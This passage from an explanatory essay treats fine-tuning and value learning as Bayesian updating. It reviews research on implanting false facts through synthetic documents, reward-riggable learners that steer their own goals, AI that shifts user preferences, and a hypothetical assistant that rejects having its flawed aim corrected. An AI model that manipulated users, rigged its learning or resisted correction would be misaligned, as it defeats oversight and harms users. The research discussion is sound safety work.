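with the last sum running over the old examples and the original prior. That sum is the correction. For the one-number model with 50 old yeses and 50 old noes, EWC's simplified loss is 12.5 times the square of the logit. If new data move the logit to 0.1, the simplified loss and the true one both rise by 0.125, and no correction is needed. If they move it to 2, the simplified loss rises by 50 and the true loss by only 43, so EWC resists the change more than the old answers justify.

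Khan shows that several familiar methods differ only in how they handle this sum. EWC and VCL ignore it. Replay computes part of it directly by mixing old examples into the new data. Other methods estimate it by penalising changes in the model's predictions on old inputs. In linear regression with a full bell-curve posterior, the correction is exactly zero, so the update is Bayes' rule. Better posteriors need smaller corrections but are impractical for a large network, so a developer who wants an accurate update generally has to keep some of the old data. Khan derives these results without new experiments. He leaves open which examples to keep, though those the old model predicted badly are natural candidates.

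Developers of language models have several alternatives to weight penalties. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning, describes replaying stored examples as the most direct way to limit forgetting, though it requires a lot of storage. The survey also describes added modules as a good fit for fine-tuning. Penalties have the advantage of needing no stored examples. None of these methods keeps a full posterior, and how much a language model forgets in practice has to be measured.

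### Rewards in place of evidence

So far the new data have had a likelihood. Preference optimisation replaces it with a reward, and the standard version of that training turns out to have the form of Bayes' rule anyway. Write π₀(x) for the probability that the old model gives answer x, and π(x) for the new model's. The training maximises

average reward under π − β × KL(π, π₀)

where β sets how heavily a departure from the old model counts. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy is

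π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) ÷ Z

where r(x) is the reward and Z rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The proof takes one line of algebra. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into β log Z − β × KL(π, π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof and points out that the result was already known from research on control as inference.

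Suppose the old model gives the rewarded answer with probability 0.1, and the rewards are 1 for that answer and 0 for all others. At β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the answer's odds by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability to 0.45. At β = 0.25, it multiplies the odds by e⁴, or about 55, which raises the probability to 0.86. The odds of the other answers relative to one another don't change. An answer that the old model never gives keeps a probability of zero, just as a hypothesis with a prior of zero does in a Bayesian update.

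The old model serves as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. To be a real likelihood, exp(r/β) would have to be the probability of some event, given the answer. Korbak and colleagues introduce a yes-or-no event called "optimality" and require rewards to be zero or negative, because no probability exceeds 1. In their example, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the optimum is the old model's distribution over texts, conditional on the text being inoffensive. One could sample from it without any training by generating texts from the old model and keeping each with the probability that it is inoffensive.

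Any reward with an upper limit can be made to fit by subtracting a constant. Subtracting 1 from both rewards in the numerical example leaves the optimum unchanged, and at β = 0.5 the event then has probability 1 after the rewarded answer and 0.135 after any other. But nobody has observed such an event, and the 0.135 depends on the developer's choice of β. Halving β squares the likelihood ratio, as counting the same evidence twice would. *Foundation Priors* (Misra, 2025) uses the same exponential form to combine a researcher's prior with data generated by a language model. It explicitly treats the weight on the data as a "trust" parameter, and that term also describes 1/β well.

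The training also breaks conservation of expected evidence. Someone who didn't yet know whether the "optimality" event would happen would give it a probability of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.135 = 0.22. If it happens, the probability of the rewarded answer rises from 0.10 to 0.45, and if it doesn't, it falls to zero. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the average is still 0.10. But training always conditions on the event having happened, so anyone who knows the rewards can predict which way the model will move.

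The subject of the update has also changed, because the hypotheses are now answers and the posterior describes which answer to give in order to score well. Beliefs about what people want are in the reward model, which is fixed at this stage. Given the same scores, the formula would produce the same policy whether they came from ten raters or ten thousand. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are unreliable, citing studies in which raters agreed with one another about 70% of the time.

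When fine-tuning is repeated, methods for continual preference learning have to choose which model to measure the penalty from. If a developer uses the model from the first round as π₀ in the second, the rewards from both rounds add up, and at the exact optimum their order doesn't matter. This is sequential Bayesian updating if the second round contains new feedback. If it reuses the old feedback, the probability in the example goes from 0.45 to 0.86, as though β had been halved. If the developer instead always measures the penalty from the original model, the old feedback has no effect unless it is included again.

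### How far training stops from the optimum

The formula describes the best possible policy, which real training doesn't reach. Korbak and colleagues point out that the network may be unable to represent π*, in which case training can at best find the nearest distribution the network can represent. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that the match with Bayesian inference holds as training converges, but developers often stop early. It reports that an explicit KL penalty usually makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance from the original. At the same distance, a model trained with the penalty scores higher on the reward model but does no better at what people actually wanted.

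Korbak and colleagues list one regularity that their account doesn't explain. In a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues, the average reward rose throughout training roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The formula for π* implies this relation if rewards under the original model follow a bell curve. The gain in average reward is then the standard deviation of those rewards times √(2 × KL). But this result applies to the optimal policies for different values of β, and the policies that a training run passes through need not be optimal for any β.

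A small example shows how different those policies can be. Suppose the old model gives two answers with probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01, both earn a reward of 1, and every other answer earns 0. Under the formula, the odds between the two stay at 9 to 1 for every β, because their rewards are equal. The simplest reinforcement learning method adjusts each answer's log-odds in proportion to how often the model gives it, so the more common answer gains faster. If the developer uses small steps with no penalty and stops when the two answers' combined probability reaches one half, the odds between them are about 25 to 1, even though the raters expressed no preference for either.

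## What does fine-tuning on new documents teach a model, and what does it erase?

Fine-tuning a language model on the sentence "Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*" often fails to teach it that "*A Journey Through Time* was directed by Daphne Barrington." A person who reads the first sentence also learns the second. A Bayesian must give both the same probability, because they are true in exactly the same circumstances.

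### Drawing conclusions from new facts

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. As *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes, they fine-tuned models on sentences about fictitious celebrities, pairing names and descriptions at random so that the models couldn't have learned the answers in pretraining. When the name had always come before the description in training, models given a description gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

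*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points to the training objective. Training a model from left to right on "A is B" teaches it to predict B after A, but does not directly train it to predict A after B. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which has a different training objective, scored about 80% on one reversal task, while Llama scored 0%.

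A model can use the facts if they are in its prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, using Gemini 1.5 Flash and the celebrity data, which has 3,600 training examples. The model had to rate the right name for a description above three wrong ones. With the whole dataset in its prompt, it was right almost every time. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right, while guessing would be right a quarter of the time. It always preferred names that had come after descriptions in training, whatever the description.

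Fine-tuning did somewhat better on syllogisms made of nonsense words, such as "all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, so all troff are yomp." Lampinen and colleagues suspect that word association is enough to solve some of these. They also built a larger test from a real hierarchy of 110 categories, replacing the words with invented ones and writing 2,200 short documents about it. On this test, fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, perhaps because other facts in the documents supported them. For example, a model that has read "birds include eagles" gets extra help from "eagles have wings" when it has to say what eagles are. Putting the documents in the prompt still worked better overall, but neither method did well when the training data gave only a category's parent and the model had to infer everything else about the category.

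Their remedy is to have a model draw the conclusions before training. It reads the documents in its prompt and writes rephrasings, reversals and inferences that link one document to the others, and the developer adds this text to the fine-tuning data. On the hierarchy, fine-tuning on the expanded data often beat even having the documents in the prompt.

Fine-tuning can also teach a conclusion that no single document contains. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) claims that language models can infer a hidden structure from scattered training data and describe it. In the running example, a developer might train a model on a thousand records of one user's picks, none of which describes the user. If asked about the user, the model would answer that they prefer brief responses.

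The training loss could explain both this and the reversal curse, although they seem to conflict. Representing the user's preference improves the prediction of all thousand records, so gradient descent favours it, but being able to reverse a fact doesn't improve the prediction of any sentence in the training set.

### How firmly a model holds an implanted fact

A model might repeat a new fact when asked about it but ignore it everywhere else. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by implanting 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They ranged from plausible, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries, to absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For each fact, another language model wrote 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles, academic papers and textbooks. The researchers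 mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned the model to predict the text, a method called *synthetic document fine-tuning*.

One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model that really believed this would use it when writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The fine-tuned models generally applied their new facts in tasks like these, except when the facts were absurd. So did models that were only given a persuasive statement of the fact in their prompt.

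When the researchers challenged the models, prompted models often gave up the false fact, while fine-tuned models mostly kept it. In one test, the researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles. In another, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the fact for four turns. More reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned in the same way, kept its false facts even after 1,200 tokens of reasoning. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried training a model to believe whatever facts its prompt contained. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the model still gave up those beliefs when challenged repeatedly.

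Slocum and colleagues' results resemble Bayesian updating in that less plausible facts were harder to implant. On most measures, the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well different facts were implanted.

Repeating documents affected belief in a way that Bayes' rule doesn't allow. Models usually began to accept a fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. But when the researchers held the amount of training constant, using far fewer documents and repeating each more often didn't weaken belief in the more plausible facts. Only the absurd facts needed the extra documents. For one of them, the model gave false answers 80% of the time after training on 40,000 different documents and 50% of the time after training on 2,000 repeated ones.

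The implanted beliefs were not always consistent either. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a passage about it. In a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, linear probes could distinguish most of the implanted falsehoods from true statements, except for the most plausible ones, which were mainly about recent events. Slocum and colleagues caution that the probes may be detecting quirks of the synthetic text instead of disbelief.

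### Sources, warnings and dates

A rational reader considers where a document came from. Suppose the odds that a claim is true are 1 to 1,000, and a report from a careful newspaper is 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Three independent reports would raise the odds to 8 to 1. If two of them are copies of the third, the odds rise only to 1 to 50. If the author admits inventing the story, the report is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, and even 40,000 such reports leave the odds at 1 to 1,000.

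Models might learn some of this caution. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that training can teach a network to learn more from documents that look reliable. Slocum and colleagues looked for such an effect by making the people and institutions in their documents more or less credible. This had little effect on how strongly the models believed the facts. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief somewhat, but it also made the documents more generic, so credibility may not be the reason.

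Explicit warnings did hardly any better. The researchers put a note at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A second version of the note also listed the false claims. Both versions weakened belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on the plausible ones. When asked directly, the models correctly identified the documents as untrustworthy.

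This clearly departs from rational learning, and predicting text well does not require it. A model could learn that documents with such a warning give 450°F and continue to expect 350°F elsewhere, and its loss on the training documents would be just as low. Instead, the models mostly learned to expect 450°F elsewhere too.

Slocum and colleagues did prevent the false belief when they trained the model on conversations whose instructions said that the claims were false and that the assistant must pretend they were true. Once they removed the instructions, the model no longer endorsed the claims. The conversational format can't explain this, because ordinary warnings in conversations worked no better than warnings in documents. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role without changing its normal answers.

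A source's credibility affects models more when the conflicting claims are in their prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open models on contradictory passages from invented sources. The models preferred claims from governments and newspapers to those from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse that preference. So moving the evidence into the prompt helps a model account for source quality but doesn't stop it from counting the same evidence twice.

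Dates matter too, because a newer document may correct an older one. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) found that networks keep a trace of when they learned something. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on six datasets in turn, each containing questions and answers about different people, referred to by made-up names. A linear probe distinguished names in the first dataset from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, including names not used to train the probe. After further fine-tuning, the model itself could report a name's training stage correctly about 80% of the time.

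That trace could help a model decide between an old claim and a new one, but the experiments don't show that models use it this way. The trace also reflects when the model was trained on a document, not when the document was written. Training a model today on a newspaper from 1990 would make the newspaper's claims look recent.

### Measuring what a model forgets

A Bayesian can learn about cakes without forgetting any chemistry, but a network stores both in the same weights, so learning about one can damage its knowledge of the other. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) found that teaching a model new facts can make it hallucinate more about things it learned in pretraining. The main cause was interference between facts with similar internal representations, and the model forgot more when those representations overlapped more.

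Researchers usually measure forgetting by comparing average scores on standard tests before and after training, but averages can hide forgetting. A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly both times may have lost ten correct answers and gained ten others. Harmon (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore counts losses and gains question by question. Further pretraining on a specialist subject caused moderate forgetting. Post-training a base model usually caused low to moderate forgetting, along with larger gains in mathematics and logic. When Harmon trained models that had already gone through post-training, small datasets changed little in either direction, and larger ones had mixed effects.

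How much a model forgets depends on the training method as well as the data. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They then compared versions that had learned the new task equally well on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common-sense reasoning and programming. Reinforcement learning left the old abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning damaged them substantially, most of all when the new task was mathematics.

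Forgetting depended closely on the KL divergence between the old and new models' answers on the *new* task. A curve fitted to this divergence alone accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image network. A developer can measure this divergence without any of the old data.

Reinforcement learning changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning does because it trains on answers the model already gives, whereas supervised examples may contain answers the model would almost never produce. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and the old model gives A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer otherwise. Reinforcement learning that rewards both correct answers could reach 99% accuracy with A at 0.825 and B at 0.165, a KL divergence of 1.18 from the old model. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that all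 show B might reach the same accuracy with A at 0.005 and B at 0.985, a divergence of 3.55.

The researchers tested this directly on the small image network, which had to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. The researchers calculated which correct labels were closest to the network's existing behaviour, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning was therefore not essential for limiting forgetting, which depended on how far the network's answers had to move.

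Later work has found limits to this rule. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's internal circuits, though it learned the new task more slowly. But in that study, KL divergence alone did not fully predict forgetting. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports catastrophic forgetting with several reinforcement learning methods in models that handle images and text. It argues that forgetting depends on how much the model's behaviour changes on *earlier* tasks, which a KL penalty on the current task doesn't control. Its method estimates that change with the Fisher information, which elastic weight consolidation also uses. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise found that the standard KL penalty helped only modestly.

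*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found very little forgetting in robot-control models when reinforcement learning was combined with a large pretrained model and LoRA. Removing any of the three brought back catastrophic forgetting. The rule from *RL's Razor* therefore seems to be a good guide in the settings where it was found, but a less safe one for a long series of varied updates.

### Learning from the model's own answers

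Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a document doesn't come with one. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for one by using the same model as teacher and student. The teacher has a worked example or a passage in its prompt, while the student sees only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's. The student learns to answer as if it had just read the passage.

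After a Bayesian update, a model's forecasts should match the ones it would make with the evidence in its context. Self-distillation comes close to this. It can turn a temporary in-context update into a lasting one, but it also preserves any mistakes in how the model uses its context.

Shenfeld and colleagues used about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles to teach Qwen 2.5 7B about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its training data ended. They compared training on the articles, supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers about them, and self-distillation. Their tests included indirect questions that depended on the new facts without mentioning them, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid in 2025.

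| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

The low scores in the first row are surprising because the articles contain all the facts, and a rational reader would be able to answer most of the questions after reading them once. The model needed training in answering questions, and it generalised best when that training used its own answers.

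When the researchers taught one model three skills in sequence, self-distillation also largely preserved the earlier skills, while supervised fine-tuning lost each skill as training moved to the next. Self-distillation used about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and took four times as long. It also depends on the model being good at learning from its prompt. On science questions, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-weight model, but four points better with 7 billion weights and seven points better with 14 billion.

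The method works less well for large changes in behaviour, such as teaching a model to write out its reasoning when it doesn't already do so. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes further failures in models that reason at length. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from noisy examples and user conversations to future work, but most feedback on a deployed assistant would come in those forms.

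Another approach is to change only a few weights. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) uses networks with *memory layers*, which contain many separate slots, and training updates only the slots most relevant to the new data. On factual questions, this gave a better balance between learning and forgetting than full fine-tuning or LoRA. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to existing pretrained models. These models adapted quickly and forgot little, while fully fine-tuned models learned less and became much worse at grade-school mathematics. However, as Chen and colleagues point out, keeping new knowledge separate can weaken transfer between old and new knowledge.

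### What better data can repair

Better data can fix most reversal failures. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on ordinary text and on reversed copies that kept names intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount of computation. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) claims that a smaller addition to the training data is enough.

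But these repairs may only teach the conclusions they spell out. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that models could reverse a fact only if training explicitly made them predict the name they would later have to recall. The models seemed to store the two directions as separate entries instead of one fact. Each conclusion may need its own training signal, and a thousand facts form 499,500 pairs, any of which might imply something new. A model can write out the useful inferences, as in Lampinen and colleagues' remedy, but it will miss some.

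Training on more varied documents helps a model apply what it has learned more widely. Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents each time but varied the number of different prompts they used. More variety hardly affected the model's answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved performance on questions about a fact's indirect consequences.

How much a model forgets depends only partly on the new training data. In the even-and-odd experiment, choosing different correct labels reduced forgetting, but the best labels depended on what the network already did, so no dataset can be ideal for every model. Related facts can also interfere with each other even when every new document is true and well written. Reducing this interference means restricting how the weights or outputs change, or mixing old data back in.

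Fine-tuning fails to weigh evidence because the gradient update has no term for the author's reliability or for whether the document is a copy. A network may learn to keep unreliable documents separate, as it did when instructed to pretend, but it isn't guaranteed to. A developer can remove false documents and duplicates only after identifying them.

Later training on balanced data doesn't completely remove the effects of order either. After teaching their model the six datasets in turn, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained it for 30 more passes on all six shuffled together. A probe could still distinguish names in the first dataset from names in the last one with 63% accuracy, where chance is 50%.

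## What must value learning get right in order to converge?

Fine-tuning gives some evidence too much weight and some too little, but an AI could still reach the right values if later evidence corrected its mistakes. Roger Dearnaley argued for this in 2024, in online essays about *value learning*, in which an AI aims to act on human values, knows that it doesn't fully understand them, and learns about them in a roughly Bayesian way. Dearnaley argues that such an AI will converge on full alignment unless its prior is hopeless. He calls the region of starting points that lead there a *basin of attraction*.

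A language model would supply the prior, because its training text contains a huge amount of information about what people want. The updating would come from fine-tuning on new information, or from periodic retraining on the old data plus whatever the AI had gathered since.

The idea of an AI that is unsure of its own goal goes at least as far back as *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011). A *utility function* gives each outcome a number for its value. The paper proposed giving an agent many candidate utility functions, each with a probability that depends on what the agent has seen and done, and having it maximise their probability-weighted average. In the running example, suppose a brief answer is worth 8 to a user who wants brief answers and 5 to one who wants full answers, while a full answer is worth 0 to the first user and 6 to the second. If the probability that the user wants brief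 answers is 0.22, a brief answer has an expected value of 5.7 and a full one 4.7, so the assistant should send the brief answer even though the user probably prefers full ones.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL; Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models value learning as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward depends on, so the robot has a reason to learn this and the human has a reason to teach it.

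In one of their examples, the players make paperclips and staples, and one paperclip plus one staple is worth 1. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 and a staple 0.51. A human working alone would make two staples. A robot with a uniform prior would infer only that staples are worth more, estimate a paperclip's value at 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If both players understand that one of each means "about equal", the human can make one of each instead, which is worth only 0.02 less than two staples. The robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

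### How bad can the prior be?

A short theorem about Bayesian forecasts supports Dearnaley's tolerance for poor priors. The probability that a Bayesian gives to a whole dataset is a sum of prior times likelihood, which is at least as large as any one of its terms. So for every hypothesis h

P(data) ≥ prior of h × P(data | h)

Taking negative logarithms turns this into a statement about log-loss:

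Bayesian's total log-loss ≤ total log-loss of h + log(1/prior of h)

In the running example, the hypothesis "full" has a total loss of 1.43 on the two picks, and the assistant's loss is 1.53. The gap of 0.10 is within the limit of log(1/0.7), or 0.36.

If the true hypothesis has a prior of 1/1000, the Bayesian's total log-loss is at most 6.9 nats higher than that of someone who knew the truth from the start (a nat is the unit of log-loss with natural logarithms). This limit holds however long the dataset is, so over a million choices the average difference is at most 0.0000069 nats per choice. A prior of one in a million only doubles the limit, to 13.8 nats. The proof requires no assumption about how the data arise, and the limit is finite unless the prior is zero.

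A similar guarantee holds for a learner that gives evidence too little weight. If it uses a tempered posterior with a power below 1, the limit is log(1/prior) divided by that power. In the earlier SGD example, a common learning rate resulted in a power of 1/50, which raises the limit from 6.9 to 345 nats. This is still tiny over a million choices.

Counting evidence too often can do more damage. Suppose one hypothesis gives brief picks a probability of 80% and another gives them 20%, with equal priors, and the picks alternate between brief and full. A Bayesian's total loss never exceeds that of either hypothesis by more than log 2. A learner that counts each pick twice overreacts each time, and its total loss grows by 0.31 nats more than either hypothesis's with every pair of picks, for as long as the alternation continues. Repeated passes over a small fine-tuning set risk the same error.

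Even the exact theorem covers only forecasts of what the learner observes. If two hypotheses about a person's values predict the same choices, their relative odds never change, and the learner can forecast perfectly while being wrong about the values. Log-loss also measures surprise, not harm. A learner can incur its full 6.9 nats of loss on a single event, which could be the only one that mattered, by giving it a probability of 1/1000 before it happens.

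### When people choose badly

To infer values from choices, a learner needs a model of how people make mistakes. Suppose full answers are better for a student, but the student is often tired and picks the brief version 60 times out of 100. The learner assumes that people pick what is better for them 80% of the time, so each brief pick multiplies the odds that brief answers are better by four, and each full pick divides them by four. After 100 picks, the log-odds that brief answers are better are 20 × log 4 = 27.7, which means odds of about a trillion to one in favour of the wrong value. After 1,000 picks at the same rate, the log-odds are 277.

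More data makes this worse, and the theorem doesn't help, because "brief is better" does predict the picks better under the learner's assumption. A mistaken reliability figure does much less harm when people choose well more than half the time. If the student picked the full version 60 times out of 100, the learner would reach the right answer, but with log-odds of 27.7 when the evidence justifies only 8.1.

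The learner can't fix this by also estimating the student's reliability from the picks alone. "Brief is better, and the student is right 60% of the time" gives every sequence of picks the same probability as "full is better, and the student is right 40% of the time", so the learner can't distinguish the two however many picks it sees.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this result. They describe a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, which turns the person's wants into behaviour and includes all their biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so even an observer who could predict everything a person would do could not deduce what the person wants.

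Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring simple explanations, so Armstrong and Mindermann tested that approach, measuring simplicity by program length. They found that several absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. One is that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. Another is that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do. A third is that the person is perfectly irrational and wants the opposite.

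A realistic explanation of a person's behavior has to be longer because it must describe their biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in a realistic explanation gives another of about the same length, in which the person tries and fails to get the opposite of what they really want. These results assume a reasonable programming language, and the claim that realistic explanations are longer is a conjecture with qualitative support.

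Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observation alone can't supply the *normative assumptions* a learner needs, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They note that people often agree about one another's motives and errors, so people must share some of these assumptions.

Probably the best argument for starting with a language model is that its training text is full of people describing temptations, regrets and bad decisions, so its prior includes many of the judgements that a simplicity prior lacks. But writing is also behaviour, so the designer still has to assume that what people write about their mistakes is mostly right. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that such judgements differ between cultures, and that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

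Better algorithms still need this assumption. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) makes CIRL much faster to solve and relaxes its requirement that the human be rational, but the designer then has to supply some other model of the human. A contributor to the online discussion *Is CIRL a promising agenda*, who likes the approach, says nobody has a satisfactory model of how preferences relate to observations.

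### Evidence the learner can steer

An AI that acts while it learns can affect what it will learn. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, an agent of Dewey's type judges each possible future by the values it would hold in that future. It may therefore favour futures in which it has "learned" that its goal is easy. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) worked out when some agents have this problem and designed an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

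*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts whatever answer comes first. Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. The child will ask the mother even if asking her loses the child a point under either goal, because 10 − 1 is more than 1. The paper calls such a learning process *riggable*.

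They also trained simple agents in a small grid world based on this example. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. Without an answer, it split its belief equally between the two careers and went straight for the banker's money. It expected a score of 4.9, but its score under the correct goal was −0.1.

If conservation of expected evidence holds whatever the agent does, it rules out rigging, but it doesn't rule out all manipulation. Suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, and the mother's answer is the correct one. The agent's expected belief is the same whichever parent it asks, so the process is not riggable. But the father is closer, so the agent asks him. It expects to score 5.2 but actually scores 2.45, while an agent that asks the mother scores 5.0.

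The stronger requirement is that learning be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the right goal depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions can't change. Armstrong and colleagues show how to use a counterfactual to make any learning process uninfluenceable. For example, an agent told to pursue the goal that someone will write down in an hour can write the goal first itself. It gains nothing by doing this if it is told instead to pursue the goal that the person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on.

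The drawback is that the designers have to define the learning process rigorously in advance. If people can modify it while the agent is running, Armstrong and colleagues expect that it will almost certainly be riggable. This is awkward for fine-tuning, which is attractive partly because developers can change course whenever they discover a mistake.

In the comments on Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, questioned whether a properly Bayesian learner could have this problem. In the usual Bayesian model, a person's preferences exist before the AI does anything and influence what the person says. If the AI knows it pressured a user into saying "brief", it won't treat the answer as evidence, and if it doesn't know that its pressure affects the answer, it has no reason to pressure the user. Christiano could produce the problem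 only by specifying an update rule directly, without deriving it from a model, or by making preferences depend on the AI's actions.

Armstrong replied that most proposals for value learning break these conditions and that he had not seen a decent Bayesian one. He added that a bad model can produce behaviour that looks like manipulation. If an AI assumes that people are perfectly rational, and someone threatened with a gun reports being maximally happy, the AI will conclude that people enjoy being held at gunpoint. Christiano agreed that it is very difficult to specify how observations relate to preferences.

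Fine-tuning fits one of Christiano's exceptions because developers specify its update rule directly. The experiments with false documents suggest that the source of evidence has little effect on how fine-tuning changes the weights, so an answer that a model coaxed out of a user could change them as much as a spontaneous one. Whether a model would exploit this depends partly on whether its training rewards planning across updates.

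### Preferences that change

If an AI is changing someone's preferences, somebody has to decide whether the old preferences or the new ones should count, even if the hypotheses include the change.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 by his current standards, but it also turns him into a believer, who would score each further one at +100. An AI that maximises the sum of Bob's scores, each judged by his standards at the time, will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because −100 + 100 + 100 is more than the 0 it gets by showing him none. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained with reinforcement learning implicitly have this objective.

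An AI that maximises Bob's *initial* score would leave him alone. But if he is already a believer when the AI learns his preferences, it will keep him a believer and pull him back if he starts to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues suggest that training a reward model once and then optimising it can have this effect. Periodically retraining the reward model might not help, because Bob, once a believer, would ask for more conspiracy theories each time. Each retraining could then learn his current preferences correctly without undoing the damage.

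Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI whose user can change. All of them either risk encouraging influence that users wouldn't want or are too cautious to be useful. One of the most cautious lets the AI act only if every possible version of the user would prefer the action to the AI doing nothing, so in Bob's case the AI does nothing.

We can't tell from the scores alone whether an influence is bad. A child who hates piano practice at first and later loves it could have the same scores as Bob, yet many people would approve of a teacher who encouraged that change. Distinguishing education from manipulation requires a normative assumption beyond those about human error.

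### Knowing values and holding them

An AI could learn exactly what people value without caring about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues deliberately separate learning a person's values from adopting them. A robot that watches someone in the morning should learn that the person wants coffee, but it should not want coffee itself. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the robot's objective is always to serve the human, and learning changes only its beliefs about the human.

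A language model has no such separation built in. Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights that produce both its knowledge of people and its tendency to help them. When developers fine-tune a model to correct its beliefs about human values, they could therefore also change how much it acts on them.

A slightly wrong aim, unlike a slightly wrong belief, does not get corrected by more evidence. Suppose designers want an assistant to serve users' interests but accidentally give it the aim of winning users' approval. More evidence will improve its beliefs about what wins approval, but won't move its aim any closer to users' interests. If someone proposed replacing the aim, the assistant would reject the proposal because the new aim would win less approval.

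Dearnaley answers that a capable AI would see the flaw in judging the proposal that way. Any consistent set of goals scores highest by its own standard, so the result is predictable and isn't evidence of which goals are better. The AI should instead investigate which goals are closer to what its makers intended, as it would any scientific question. He supports this by arguing that a manufactured thing has the purpose its makers meant it to have, so an AI with slightly wrong goals is a faulty product that ought to be repaired.

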